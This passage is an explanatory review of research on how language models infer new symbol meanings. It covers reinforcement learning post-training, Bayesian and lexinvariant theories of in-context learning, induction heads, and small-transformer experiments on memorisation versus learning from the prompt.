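Some researchers report gains that persist with more attempts, but they often test only a small number of attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised success at both 1 and 32 attempts when applied directly to a partly trained base model. When the model was first trained on worked solutions to the same problems, the gain was mainly on single attempts. *KARL* (2026) reports that, on multi-turn agent tasks, a trained model did better in two attempts than its starting version did in sixteen. But Zhang and colleagues'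 smaller model still led by more than 8 points at 64 attempts and had lost that lead by 256, so 16 or 32 attempts are too few to show that an ability is new.

The length of training may matter too. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning led to strategies that the base model did not reach even with extensive sampling. A later NVIDIA article, *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, reports that the gains from this method shrank after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes began to fall.

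The clearest evidence for new methods comes from an artificial language whose rules the researchers controlled. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small transformer to rewrite strings of letters. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then "a". During next-token training, it saw only single steps like these. The researchers then gave it problems whose single-step solutions would not fit within a limit of 256 tokens, and rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter.

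The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a", and it reused these shortcuts on later problems.

Abdulsalam and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B the meanings of unfamiliar symbols for logical operations and then trained it to simplify circuits. It learned shortcuts that still worked when the variable names changed. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut it had never seen or needed during training. This is good evidence that a fairly small model can learn general methods for new symbols, though this model learned the symbols' meanings through changes to its weights, not from a prompt.

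The length limit makes the result less dramatic, because the base model might have solved some of the same problems one step at a time under a higher limit. The new shortcuts combined steps that the base model could already do.

Models also learned the shortcuts more readily when their earlier next-token training contained long chains of reductions. When the researchers kept the share of reductions the same but scattered them, the shortcuts developed much more slowly. In these experiments, models learned the steps and got some practice in linking them during next-token training, and reinforcement learning turned those steps into reliable methods.

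Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on long solutions written by a stronger model, a process called distillation, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Distillation usually trains the model to predict the next token of those solutions, so next-token prediction can extend a model's reasoning when the text spells out the steps, even if ordinary web text does this less well.

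### Unusual programming languages

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, are more pessimistic about next-token training. They argue that it rewards a model for learning any pattern that helps prediction, including superficial ones. For example, from text such as "5+3=8; 2+1=3", a model might learn where the plus signs and equals signs go without learning to add. They think that reasoning learned this way depends on familiar wording, and that later reinforcement learning may not be able to remove that dependence.

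Researchers tested six models on simple programming tasks in two obscure languages, Befunge and one often abbreviated to BF. The prompts gave the complete rules of the language and some worked examples. The table shows accuracy for four of the models, with ten worked examples for the printing tasks.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF: print a two-letter word | 7% | 10% | 13% | 65% |
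| BF: copy five characters | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| BF: sort five items | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word | 72% | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: list Fibonacci numbers | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: calculate a factorial | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These low scores partly reflect how hard the languages are to program in, not just how unfamiliar they are. Befunge and BF are both rare, but GPT-4o printed words perfectly in Befunge and hardly ever in BF. A Befunge program can put the word in quotation marks, whereas a BF program has to raise a counter to each letter's numerical code, which is 75 for "K", and one mistake makes the output wrong. Sorting is also much harder to program in BF than in Python.

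The copying task is better evidence for Han and colleagues' view. A BF program can copy five characters by repeating two symbols, one to read a character and one to print it. The prompt included the rules, yet GPT-4o failed every time. OpenAI's o1 solved 95% of the problems, and Han and colleagues think its extensive reinforcement learning probably helped. But if so, post-training can overcome at least part of the weakness they attribute to next-token training. These models date from 2024, so the scores do not show how current systems would do.

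Han and colleagues propose training a model to reason with reinforcement learning from the start, and storing knowledge in a separate memory that it can search. This is close to the idea of a reasoning core. They point to Go, where DeepMind's AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself and surpassed AlphaGo, which had first studied human games. In their experiment on a small Go board, they report that starting with human games limited what the model could discover in later reinforcement learning.

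The comparison with Go has an obvious weakness. Even two players who move at random will finish a game, and one will win, so a beginner can learn from the result. A model that wrote random tokens would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would have nothing to learn from. Han and colleagues recognise this and suggest starting with artificial tasks that use only a few symbols, then moving gradually to ordinary language.

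## Theory: why predicting text rewards working out what symbols mean

Superficial patterns don't help much with predicting text when symbols get their meaning from the document they appear in, although Han and colleagues worry that next-token training rewards such patterns. Suppose a program contains the line `rate = 462`, and a comment two hundred lines later states the current rate. A model that ignores the earlier line can only guess. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 900 three-digit numbers, its training penalty is 6.8. The penalty falls to 0.1 for a model that connects the two lines and gives 462 a probability of 90%.

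Readers have to work out similar things in much other text, such as who a character in a novel is, what a contract means by "the Supplier", or what an article is about. Each of these makes some later words much more likely than others, so a model that can work them out will get a lower penalty.

### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie and colleagues turned this intuition into a theory. They assume that every training document has a hidden "concept", which governs how one token leads to the next. For a biography, the concept might be the usual progression from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the later parts of a document well, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier parts, and on their account it does the same with a prompt. The probability of an output is then

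p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all possible concepts. (They write it as an integral, because concepts may vary continuously.) The first factor is the probability of the output if that concept is the right one, and the second is the probability of the concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the second factor is proportional to

p(prompt | concept) × p(concept)

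A concept therefore gets more weight if it was common in training and if it makes the prompt likely. Revising probabilities in this way is called Bayesian inference. If a prompt gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi, a concept that pairs names with occupations loses most of its weight because it makes those nationalities unlikely. "Polish" then becomes the most likely word after "Marie Curie was".

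Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the right concept wins as the number of examples grows. The weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, shrinks roughly as exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r is a negative number that measures how much worse the wrong concept predicts each one. The difficulty is that the jumps between examples, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", are improbable under every concept and can mislead the model. The proof therefore requires the evidence inside each example to outweigh the errors from these jumps:

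KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > error from the jumps

Here k is the number of tokens in an example, and each KL term measures how much the right and wrong concepts differ in their predictions for one token. Longer examples add more terms, so they help even if the extra tokens are all in the question.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The model must reproduce the training distribution exactly. The training documents must come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and produce a token from each. The prompt's concept must also be one of the concepts that generated the training data.

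To test the theory, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It did not rise when the training documents all shared one concept, or when their tokens followed one another at random. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. This failure matters most for new meanings because it suggests that the networks could select a concept they knew but not form a new one.

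Model size had a less consistent effect. With the smallest vocabulary, a 4-layer transformer scored 60%, a 12-layer one 81% and a 16-layer one 85%, although the two larger models were equally good at predicting new text. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that size helps in-context learning in ways that the training penalty does not capture. But the gap between those two models is within the margin of error, and both scored 98% with the largest vocabulary. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time, had about as many parameters as the 4-layer transformer but scored 96% with the smallest vocabulary. So a network's design can matter more than its size, at least when the design suits the data as well as the LSTM's did.

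### Objections to the Bayesian account

Real text does not come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that Xie and colleagues' result is not a theorem about arbitrary natural-language prompts. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, argue more specifically that a collection of separate concepts leaves out the way language recombines familiar parts. Probably no training document redefined π as 462 and asked for the first digit, but many documents assign values to symbols, and many discuss digits.

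Hahn and Goyal therefore model text as the product of a grammar whose operations apply to many different objects. "Capital of" is one such operation, and a list that applies it to several countries is a repetition of it. They consider an ideal predictor that completes a series of prompts with more and more examples, up to n. The total number of mistakes it makes is at most proportional to

Rₙ + D

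where D is the number of steps needed to build the task from familiar operations, and Rₙ is the added complexity of repeating an operation n times. If Rₙ grows more slowly than n, the error rate falls towards zero. A task can then be new to the predictor and still learnable, provided it has a short description in familiar terms. This bound also assumes unlimited data and capacity. However, Hahn and Goyal trained real transformers on text from such a grammar, and the transformers learned a range of tasks from examples, including some that combined skills they had never seen together.

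*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests whether trained language models behave like Bayesian reasoners. Its example is a drug trial in which the order of the patients doesn't matter. Suppose a model has seen the results for 50 patients and has to predict the result for the hundredth. It could predict directly, or it could first make up results for the patients in between. Made-up results contain no new information, so a Bayesian reasoner's prediction would be the same on average either way. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke this rule in some tests, mainly when they generated long sequences, and Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

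*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that models are not exactly Bayesian but argues that their predictions can come close. The researchers gave two Qwen2.5 models sequences of zeros and ones and compared the models' predictions with exact Bayesian ones. After 256 digits, and with a small adjustment to rule out probabilities near zero, the 7-billion-parameter model fell short of the Bayesian predictions by an average of 0.020 bits per prediction, and the 14-billion-parameter model by 0.011. For scale, a fair coin flip carries one bit. This seems the more relevant test for learning a new meaning, because a model can depend somewhat on the order of its examples and still shift towards the right meaning as they accumulate.

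Strings of digits have no strong usual meaning, though. In Gupta, Corona and colleagues' *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), models predicted flips of biased coins, and their departures from Bayesian predictions came mostly from poor starting assumptions rather than faulty updating. A model that anchors on the usual value of π might have the same problem more severely.

### Models with no fixed meanings

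Xie and colleagues' hidden concept applies to a whole document. Huang and colleagues applied a similar idea to every symbol in the vocabulary. They call a language model lexinvariant if

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), π(x₂), …, π(xₙ)) for every relabelling π

Here π is a relabelling, a rule that replaces each token with another so that no two tokens share a replacement. If the vocabulary is only a and b, for example, the model must give "aab" and "bba" the same probability. A lexinvariant model of English has no information in advance about which symbol stands for the letter e or the word "dog", but it can still represent the patterns of English and use them to work out what each symbol stands for.

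Any ordinary language model p has a lexinvariant counterpart p′, which averages over all the relabellings:

p′(x₁, …, xₙ) = average over π of p(π⁻¹(x₁), …, π⁻¹(xₙ))

where π⁻¹ undoes the relabelling. The relabelling now has the role that the concept had before, and p′ infers it from the text.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a language with only two texts, "babbbb" and "ababab", which are equally common. A lexinvariant model has to allow for swapped letters, so it considers four strings.

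| Original text | Letters unchanged | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|
| babbbb | babbbb | abaaaa |
| ababab | ababab | bababa |

After "aba", two strings are still possible, "ababab" and "abaaaa", and the next letter is equally likely to be a or b. If it is b, only "ababab" fits, so the letter after "abab" must be a, and nobody has swapped the letters.

An ordinary model that knows this language has a penalty of 0.69 for the first letter and nothing after that. The lexinvariant model has four equally likely strings to choose from, so its total penalty is 1.39. The extra 0.69 arises because it has to find out which letter is which. A vocabulary of d tokens has d! relabellings (d × (d − 1) × … × 1). Since p′ averages over all of them, including the right one, its extra penalty is at most log(d!), however long the text is. For 128 characters the limit is about 496, which is less than 1 per character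 in a text of 512 characters and 0.05 per character in a text of 10,000. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens it is about 300,000.

Huang and colleagues' theorem concerns the predictions themselves. Take any error ε and failure rate δ between 0 and one half. With probability greater than 1 − δ,

(1/T) Σ ‖p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − p′(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)‖₁ ≤ ε

provided that

T ≥ (d/ε⁴) × polylog(d, 1/ε, 1/δ)

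The sum runs over the T tokens of the text. At each token, the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. "Polylog" is a factor that grows only with powers of logarithms. So for any language, if the text is long enough, the lexinvariant model predicts nearly as well on average as the model that was given the symbols' meanings from the start. The length required grows only a little faster than the vocabulary size.

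The proof treats each relabelling as a way of predicting the next token, and p′ as a combination of these predictions, weighted by how well each relabelling predicted earlier tokens. If a new token is much more probable under some relabellings than others, it gives evidence about which is right. Otherwise, the relabellings that are still plausible give it nearly the same probability, so predicting it doesn't require knowing which is right.

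The theorem's bound is too loose to predict how much text a real model needs. Even with a large error, ε just under one half, and 128 characters, d/ε⁴ is already more than 2,000 characters, and the logarithmic factor raises the requirement much further.

### Training a lexinvariant model

Huang and colleagues trained a transformer with 150 million parameters and no fixed embeddings. They gave each token a list of random numbers that stayed the same throughout a training sequence but changed for the next one, so the model could learn what a token meant only from its use in that sequence. The output layer used the same lists, which allowed the model to predict tokens that had no permanent identity.

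They trained the lexinvariant model on sequences of up to 512 tokens and compared its perplexity with that of an ordinary model of the same size. A perplexity of 2 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. When the tokens were single characters, the lexinvariant model reached 3.38 by the end of a sequence, against 2.00 for the ordinary model. Near the start, the gap had been about nine times the ordinary model's average perplexity.

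With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed much more slowly, because a 512-token text contains only a tiny part of the vocabulary and uses many of those tokens only once. The gap closed faster on code than on ordinary English, probably because the structure of code provides more information about what each symbol does.

Huang and colleagues looked for deciphering more directly than Fang and colleagues, who had to infer it from the behaviour of ordinary models. They gave the lexinvariant model English text in a substitution cipher and trained a small second network to identify the real letters from the numbers in the model's final layer. By the last 100 characters of a sequence, the recovered cipher key had an average precision of 99.6% over 1,000 texts.

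One of their examples replaces b with z in a story in which a man called Joe is "carrying a zat". At first z could stand for b, c, h or m, since Joe might be carrying a bat, cat, hat or mat. The wind then takes the zat "off zy" force and blows it "zackward", and the model's estimate of z settles on b. The model had never seen a fixed symbol for b, so it must have inferred this from the spelling and grammar of the passage.

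Although the model could identify nearly all the letters, its perplexity was still 69% higher than the ordinary model's. The two figures cover different sets of characters, since the cipher changed only lower-case letters and perplexity also depends on capitals, digits and punctuation. The model may also be able to identify a letter without making full use of it in its predictions.

Huang and colleagues also compared the two kinds of model on two tasks that need no knowledge of the world. In one, the model looks up a symbol in a list of pairs, so that after "A→2, C→4, A→" it should answer 2. In the other, it rearranges symbols following the pattern in a few examples. They trained models on three collections of text, each with two vocabularies, so the two tasks give 12 comparisons. They report that the lexinvariant models were about four times as accurate on average. The table gives the mean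 accuracy over the 12 comparisons.

| How the researchers chose the symbols | Ordinary models | Lexinvariant models |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from the whole vocabulary | 23% | 70% |
| In proportion to how often they occur in text | 50% | 69% |

The advantage is much smaller in the second row, and the ordinary model did better in one of the 12 comparisons. Huang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary model can raise its score a lot by guessing common letters. Another likely reason is that symbols drawn evenly from 32,000 tokens are mostly rare, so an ordinary model has had little chance to learn good embeddings for them. Much of the fourfold gain may therefore reflect the ordinary model's trouble with rare symbols rather than weaker reasoning. Even so, a 19-point gain with common symbols is substantial for two models of the same size.

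The results partly support the idea of a reasoning core, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a model that discounts knowledge might reason as well as a larger one. But they say that a fully lexinvariant model is unsuitable for practical tasks, because it has to treat all tokens that have not yet appeared in a text alike. It cannot answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of France unless the prompt has already mentioned Paris.

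They also tried a compromise in which each token had a 20% chance of losing its usual identity. On a varied set of language tasks, this model did better than an ordinary one about five times for every four times it did worse. The gains were mostly on tasks that involved retrieving information from the prompt.

### An odds calculation for a redefined word

A lexinvariant model starts with no preference between meanings, whereas an ordinary model starts with a strong one. Bayes' rule shows how much evidence it would take to overcome that preference. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a word has its usual meaning, and that each new use in the prompt is ten times likelier if the word has a new meaning. After n uses,

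odds for the usual meaning = 1,000 ÷ 10ⁿ

Three uses bring the odds to even, and five make the new meaning the favourite by 100 to 1.

Larger models may associate symbols more strongly with their usual meanings but also learn more from each example. Suppose a larger model starts with odds of 100,000 to 1 in favour of the usual meaning, and each new use shifts the odds towards the new meaning by a factor of 100.

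| New uses in the prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 for the usual meaning | 100,000 to 1 for the usual meaning |
| 1 | 100 to 1 for the usual meaning | 1,000 to 1 for the usual meaning |
| 2 | 10 to 1 for the usual meaning | 10 to 1 for the usual meaning |
| 3 | Even | 10 to 1 for the new meaning |
| 4 | 10 to 1 for the new meaning | 1,000 to 1 for the new meaning |
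| 5 | 100 to 1 for the new meaning | 100,000 to 1 for the new meaning |

An explicit definition could work differently from a series of uses. If a definition is plain enough to multiply the odds of the new meaning by 5,000 in both models, the smaller model's odds will be 5 to 1 for the new meaning and the larger model's will be 20 to 1 for the usual one. The same pair of models could then show both trends, with the larger model doing better on flipped labels and worse on Redefine.

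These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has measured them, and other choices would give other results. For instance, if the larger model used evidence better but had no stronger preference, it would be more flexible throughout.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested how base models of different sizes update on evidence. They gave each model a piece of evidence, such as someone's taste for social observers, and measured how far it shifted the model's odds between two options, such as Shakespeare and Jane Austen as that person's favourite author. They compared this shift with the one implied by the model's own probabilities. The two agreed better in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 14 billion parameters. But all the models updated too little, and their shifts were typically only 30% to 50% of the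 right size on a logarithmic scale. If its shifts were 50% of the right size, the smaller model in the table would need six uses to reach even odds instead of three.

Larger models may also update too much. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven post-trained models with 3 to 70 billion parameters a series of coin flips, one at a time, and asked for the probability of heads on the next flip. After 75 heads in 100 flips, a Bayesian reasoner who began with no view about the coin would say 74.5%. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. This fits the assumption that larger models respond more strongly to evidence, but the experiment does not test the other assumption, because a coin has no usual meaning to overcome.

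The calculation also treats every use as independent evidence. Ten sentences from one document usually tell a reader less than ten sentences from separate sources would, and *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) proposes a model of in-context learning that allows for this. The evidence grows as N^(1−α), where N is the length of the context and α sets how quickly the returns diminish. The model changes its mind at

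N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

where b is the initial log odds for the new hypothesis and γ is the strength of the evidence. With the smaller model's numbers, −b/γ is 3, so the change comes at the third use if α is 0 and at the ninth if α is 0.5. Models also don't give all the information in a prompt equal weight, as *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* reports.

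A model that reasons before it answers can sometimes do the calculation explicitly. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds of proteins with fictional names, properties and experiments, and asked models to identify a protein from the results. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered directly. Recent reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler worlds, and came close in the harder ones when they could run code. These models applied a known method to new symbols, which is not evidence that next-token prediction does the same calculation implicitly.

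### Why a network might not learn to infer meanings

These theories all show that inference lowers the training penalty, but memorising can lower it too, so they don't show that a particular network will learn to infer. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found that whether a network learned to infer or memorise depended on the variety of its training data. The networks were small transformers trained to work out a hidden set of eight weights from up to 16 numerical examples.

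When training included about 64 sets of weights or fewer, the network behaved like a Bayesian reasoner who believed that no other sets existed, and it did badly on new ones. Its performance on new sets came close to the best possible once the number of training sets passed a threshold of roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Its training penalty was then slightly higher than it would have been if the network had memorised the training sets.

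Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. Their result is weaker evidence against a broader Bayesian account, because the network's method was close to optimal for a setting where any set of weights is possible. The method in effect allowed for more variety than the training tasks contained, as a model's method must if the model is to use a new meaning. Networks with more layers or larger embeddings also had a higher threshold, so a small network may need less variety before it stops memorising, although this experiment involved no language or facts.

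Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain such results as a compromise between accuracy and simplicity. Memorising predicts the training tasks better, but it becomes more complicated as the number of tasks grows, whereas a general method does not. On three kinds of artificial task, a formula based on this compromise predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly. The compromise also explains why networks trained on a moderate number of tasks first learned the general method and then lost it as training continued. The small gain in accuracy from memorising eventually outweighed its complexity.

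Lexinvariant training avoids this problem by changing every symbol's embedding in every sequence, and in-context algebra gives small transformers a similar challenge with mathematical symbols. In ordinary text, the benefit of working out a symbol's meaning from context varies by symbol. The variable `x` means something different in almost every program, so a model gains little by memorising a value for it. The number π has the same value in nearly every document, and a model that always assumes that value will predict worse only in the rare text that defines π differently.

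## Small transformers trained on controlled data

Ordinary text contains both symbols whose meanings change, like `x`, and symbols whose meanings are fixed, like π. Researchers who generate their own training data can choose the mixture and see what a network learns from it. They mostly use small transformers, which they can train many times and then examine internally.

### Induction heads

One simple way for a model to use a prompt is to predict that sequences in it will repeat. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a story, it will probably do so again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) traced this kind of prediction to pairs of attention heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which scores the earlier positions and copies information from them in its own way. The table shows how two heads in different layers handle the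 made-up sequence "zib kov mel zib".

| Position | Token | Record added by the first head | Does the record match the current token, "zib"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zib | None | No |
| 2 | kov | Previous token: zib | Yes |
| 3 | mel | Previous token: kov | No |
| 4 (current) | zib | Previous token: mel | No |

The first head adds a record of the previous token to each position. The second, called an induction head, compares the current token with these records, finds the match at position 2 and raises the probability that "kov" comes next. These steps work for any two tokens, including ones that never appeared together in training. The second head uses the first one's records, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this.

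Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the average loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, which corresponds to making the correct token 1.5 times as probable, and it then stayed roughly constant. Induction heads formed in the same short period. Models with only one layer showed neither change. Afterwards, models were better at completing "Dursleys" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the name recurs, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because they predicted "Mrs Dursley" again.

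The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads caused the improvement. Models may be learning to combine layers in general at this stage, which would make other mechanisms possible too. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered some models so that a head could match on a mixture of each token and the one before it, which lets a single layer form an induction head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than unaltered ones did. The researchers also switched off individual heads in small trained models and found that, in models made only of attention layers, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

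Most transformers also have MLP layers, which process each position separately and make the effect of switching off a head harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their large models. They graded their evidence as follows.

| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | They account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention layers only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
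| Small, with MLP layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Part of the case for large models came from attention heads that copied random sequences but could also match by meaning. In one test, each line had two words and a label, which was 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. When a new line began "January bird", one head in the largest model attended mainly to lines like "April fish: 0" and not to "grey bird: 2". On such problems, the head put about 65% of its attention on the right category. The labels were new, but the match depended on stored knowledge that January and April are both months.

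Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, later compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. They switched off each type in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Switching off function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially. Switching off induction heads that were not also among the top function-vector heads reduced it only about as much as switching off random heads, at least in models with over a billion parameters.

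The two studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Induction heads still mattered more for the drop in penalty between early and late tokens in all but the smallest models, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split. Induction heads also seem essential for learning unfamiliar sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers switched off the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the models could only guess the next token of artificial sequences. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt speculate that copying may help a model develop more abstract methods.

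Olsson and colleagues found that the penalty fell about as much between the 50th and 500th tokens in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, which is encouraging for small models. The large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, perhaps partly because they knew more about the world. But their penalty was already lower at the 50th token, and an equal drop from there is probably harder to achieve.

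### Data that favour learning from the prompt

A transformer with two or more layers may still memorise during training instead of learning from its prompt. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, investigated which data favour each outcome. They trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth character for the transformer to label. The characters came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people.

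In the basic version, each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the character to be labelled also appeared three times among the first eight characters, so the network could copy its label from there. Chan and colleagues tested copying and memorising separately. In one test, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two new characters, so the network could learn the labels only from the prompt. In the other, the network had to recall the label of a familiar character that did not appear earlier in the prompt.

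| Property of the training data | More learning from the prompt | More memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| When a character appears | In bursts within a sequence | Scattered across sequences |
| Number of characters | Many, each rare (up to 12,800, using rotated and mirrored copies) | Few, each common (100) |
| Labels for each character | Several, with one used throughout a given sequence | One, which never changes |
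| Images of each character | 20 people's handwriting | One identical image |

Learning from the prompt required both bursts and a large number of characters. It also helped to change a character's label from one sequence to the next, like a variable name in code. The effect of varied handwriting surprised the researchers because it makes the task harder, but it hindered memorising more than it hindered learning from the prompt.

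Chan and colleagues also gave familiar characters new labels, which is a simple form of redefinition. The networks did about as well on these as on new characters, so there was little sign of anchoring. This is unsurprising because the networks that learned best from prompts had memorised few labels.

In these experiments a network that gained one ability tended to lose the other. Large language models clearly have both, and Chan and colleagues found that a skewed distribution could produce the same result. They made the character of rank r appear with a probability proportional to

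1/r^α

With α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the networks learned from prompts but did not memorise. With α = 1, the second most common character appears half as often as the first, and the hundredth appears a hundredth as often. The networks then memorised the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones from a prompt. With a stronger skew, they could no longer learn new characters from a prompt. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow the α = 1 pattern, although the best value for a network may depend on how researchers train it. Memorising common symbols therefore need not prevent a model from learning rare ones. GPT-3, for example, could know the value of π and still use the made-up word "Gigamuru".

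Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never did better than chance in the new-character test, even with as many parameters as the transformer. But an LSTM outperformed a small transformer in Xie and colleagues' experiments, probably because the task was different. Labelling a character requires finding its match among several earlier images, which attention does directly, whereas Xie and colleagues' networks had to infer which of five patterns had produced a text.

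### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped most training runs at 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained networks for up to 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. The networks' ability to learn from the prompt rose, peaked and then declined, while their memory for labels slowly improved. The training penalty kept falling, so a developer who watched only the penalty would not have noticed that decline.

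Copying from the prompt already solved every training sequence, so it is not obvious why memorising replaced it. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention always gives some weight to the wrong images, so using memorised labels could lead to a slightly lower penalty. They did not test this explanation.

There is evidence that in-context learning and memorisation compete for space inside the network. Making a network wider, with longer lists of numbers at each position, raised the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline. Adding layers did not consistently help. Extra width also helped on data that the network could only memorise, but made no consistent difference on data that it could solve only from the prompt. The wider networks therefore probably kept their in-context learning for longer because memorised labels left more room for it. This supports the idea that a small model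 would learn better from prompts if it had less to memorise.

A penalty on large weights stopped the decline for as long as the researchers trained the networks, but these networks memorised few or no labels. Applying the penalty only to the MLP layers, or only to the layers that processed the images, also reduced the decline, but applying it only to the attention layers did not. Earlier research had linked MLP layers with stored facts.

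Developers often train small language models on far more text than is efficient for reaching a given penalty, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Singh and colleagues warn that this could weaken in-context learning, though they did not test any language models. In their experiments, using more characters slowed the decline in in-context learning, and a moderate skew in the characters' frequency delayed it. Language has both properties, which may be why nobody had reported this decline in large language models by 2023.

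### How the two strategies compete and help each other

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined what replaces in-context learning when it fades. They gave a two-layer transformer with no MLP layers two labelled characters and a third to label. Suppose that character X always has the label 24 in training and Y always has 25. A test prompt then pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, and asks for the label of X. Early in training the network mostly answers 25, following the prompt, but by the end it answers 24, the label X has in the training data.

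The final network still relied on the prompt, taking the possible answers from it and using its memory to choose between them. It did little better than guessing when the correct label was absent from the prompt. When the correct label for X, 24, appeared next to an unrelated character, the network chose it over the other available label 98.7% of the time. Liu similarly argued that language models treat the labels in worked examples as a list of permitted answers. This would also make a model keep to the usual labels when a prompt flips them, because both labels still appear in the prompt and the model uses its memory to pick between them.

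The old and new strategies shared much of their circuitry. The induction heads in the second layer stayed nearly unchanged after the switch, while the heads in the first layer stopped copying from the previous token and attended to the current one instead. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, the network's behaviour hardly changed.

Sharing also helped in-context learning to start. The researchers trained a network on sequences in which the labels changed every time, so that only the prompt could supply the answer. The network struggled to learn, but it learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had already learned the hybrid strategy. In-context learning therefore appeared more easily when it was not the only way to solve the task, but it did not appear at all once the hybrid strategy had fully formed.

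Singh and colleagues reproduced this rise and fall with a simple formula for the training loss:

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

Here E₁ is the error of in-context learning, which depends on three lists of numbers, a, b and c. E₂ is the error of the hybrid strategy, which depends on d, b and c. Because the formula multiplies the errors, improving either strategy lowers the loss, and progress on the shared lists b and c helps both. The last term penalises a network for keeping both a and d, which makes the strategies compete. Because μ is a small positive number, only the hybrid strategy can bring the loss to zero. In the simulation, d was eight times as long as a and took longer to learn, so in-context learning appeared first and the hybrid strategy later replaced it.

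The formula implies that in-context learning would last if it could predict as well as the hybrid strategy. To test this, the researchers made the matching image in the prompt identical to the one the network had to label, which made matching easier. In-context learning then lasted in both the two-layer network and a 12-layer one.
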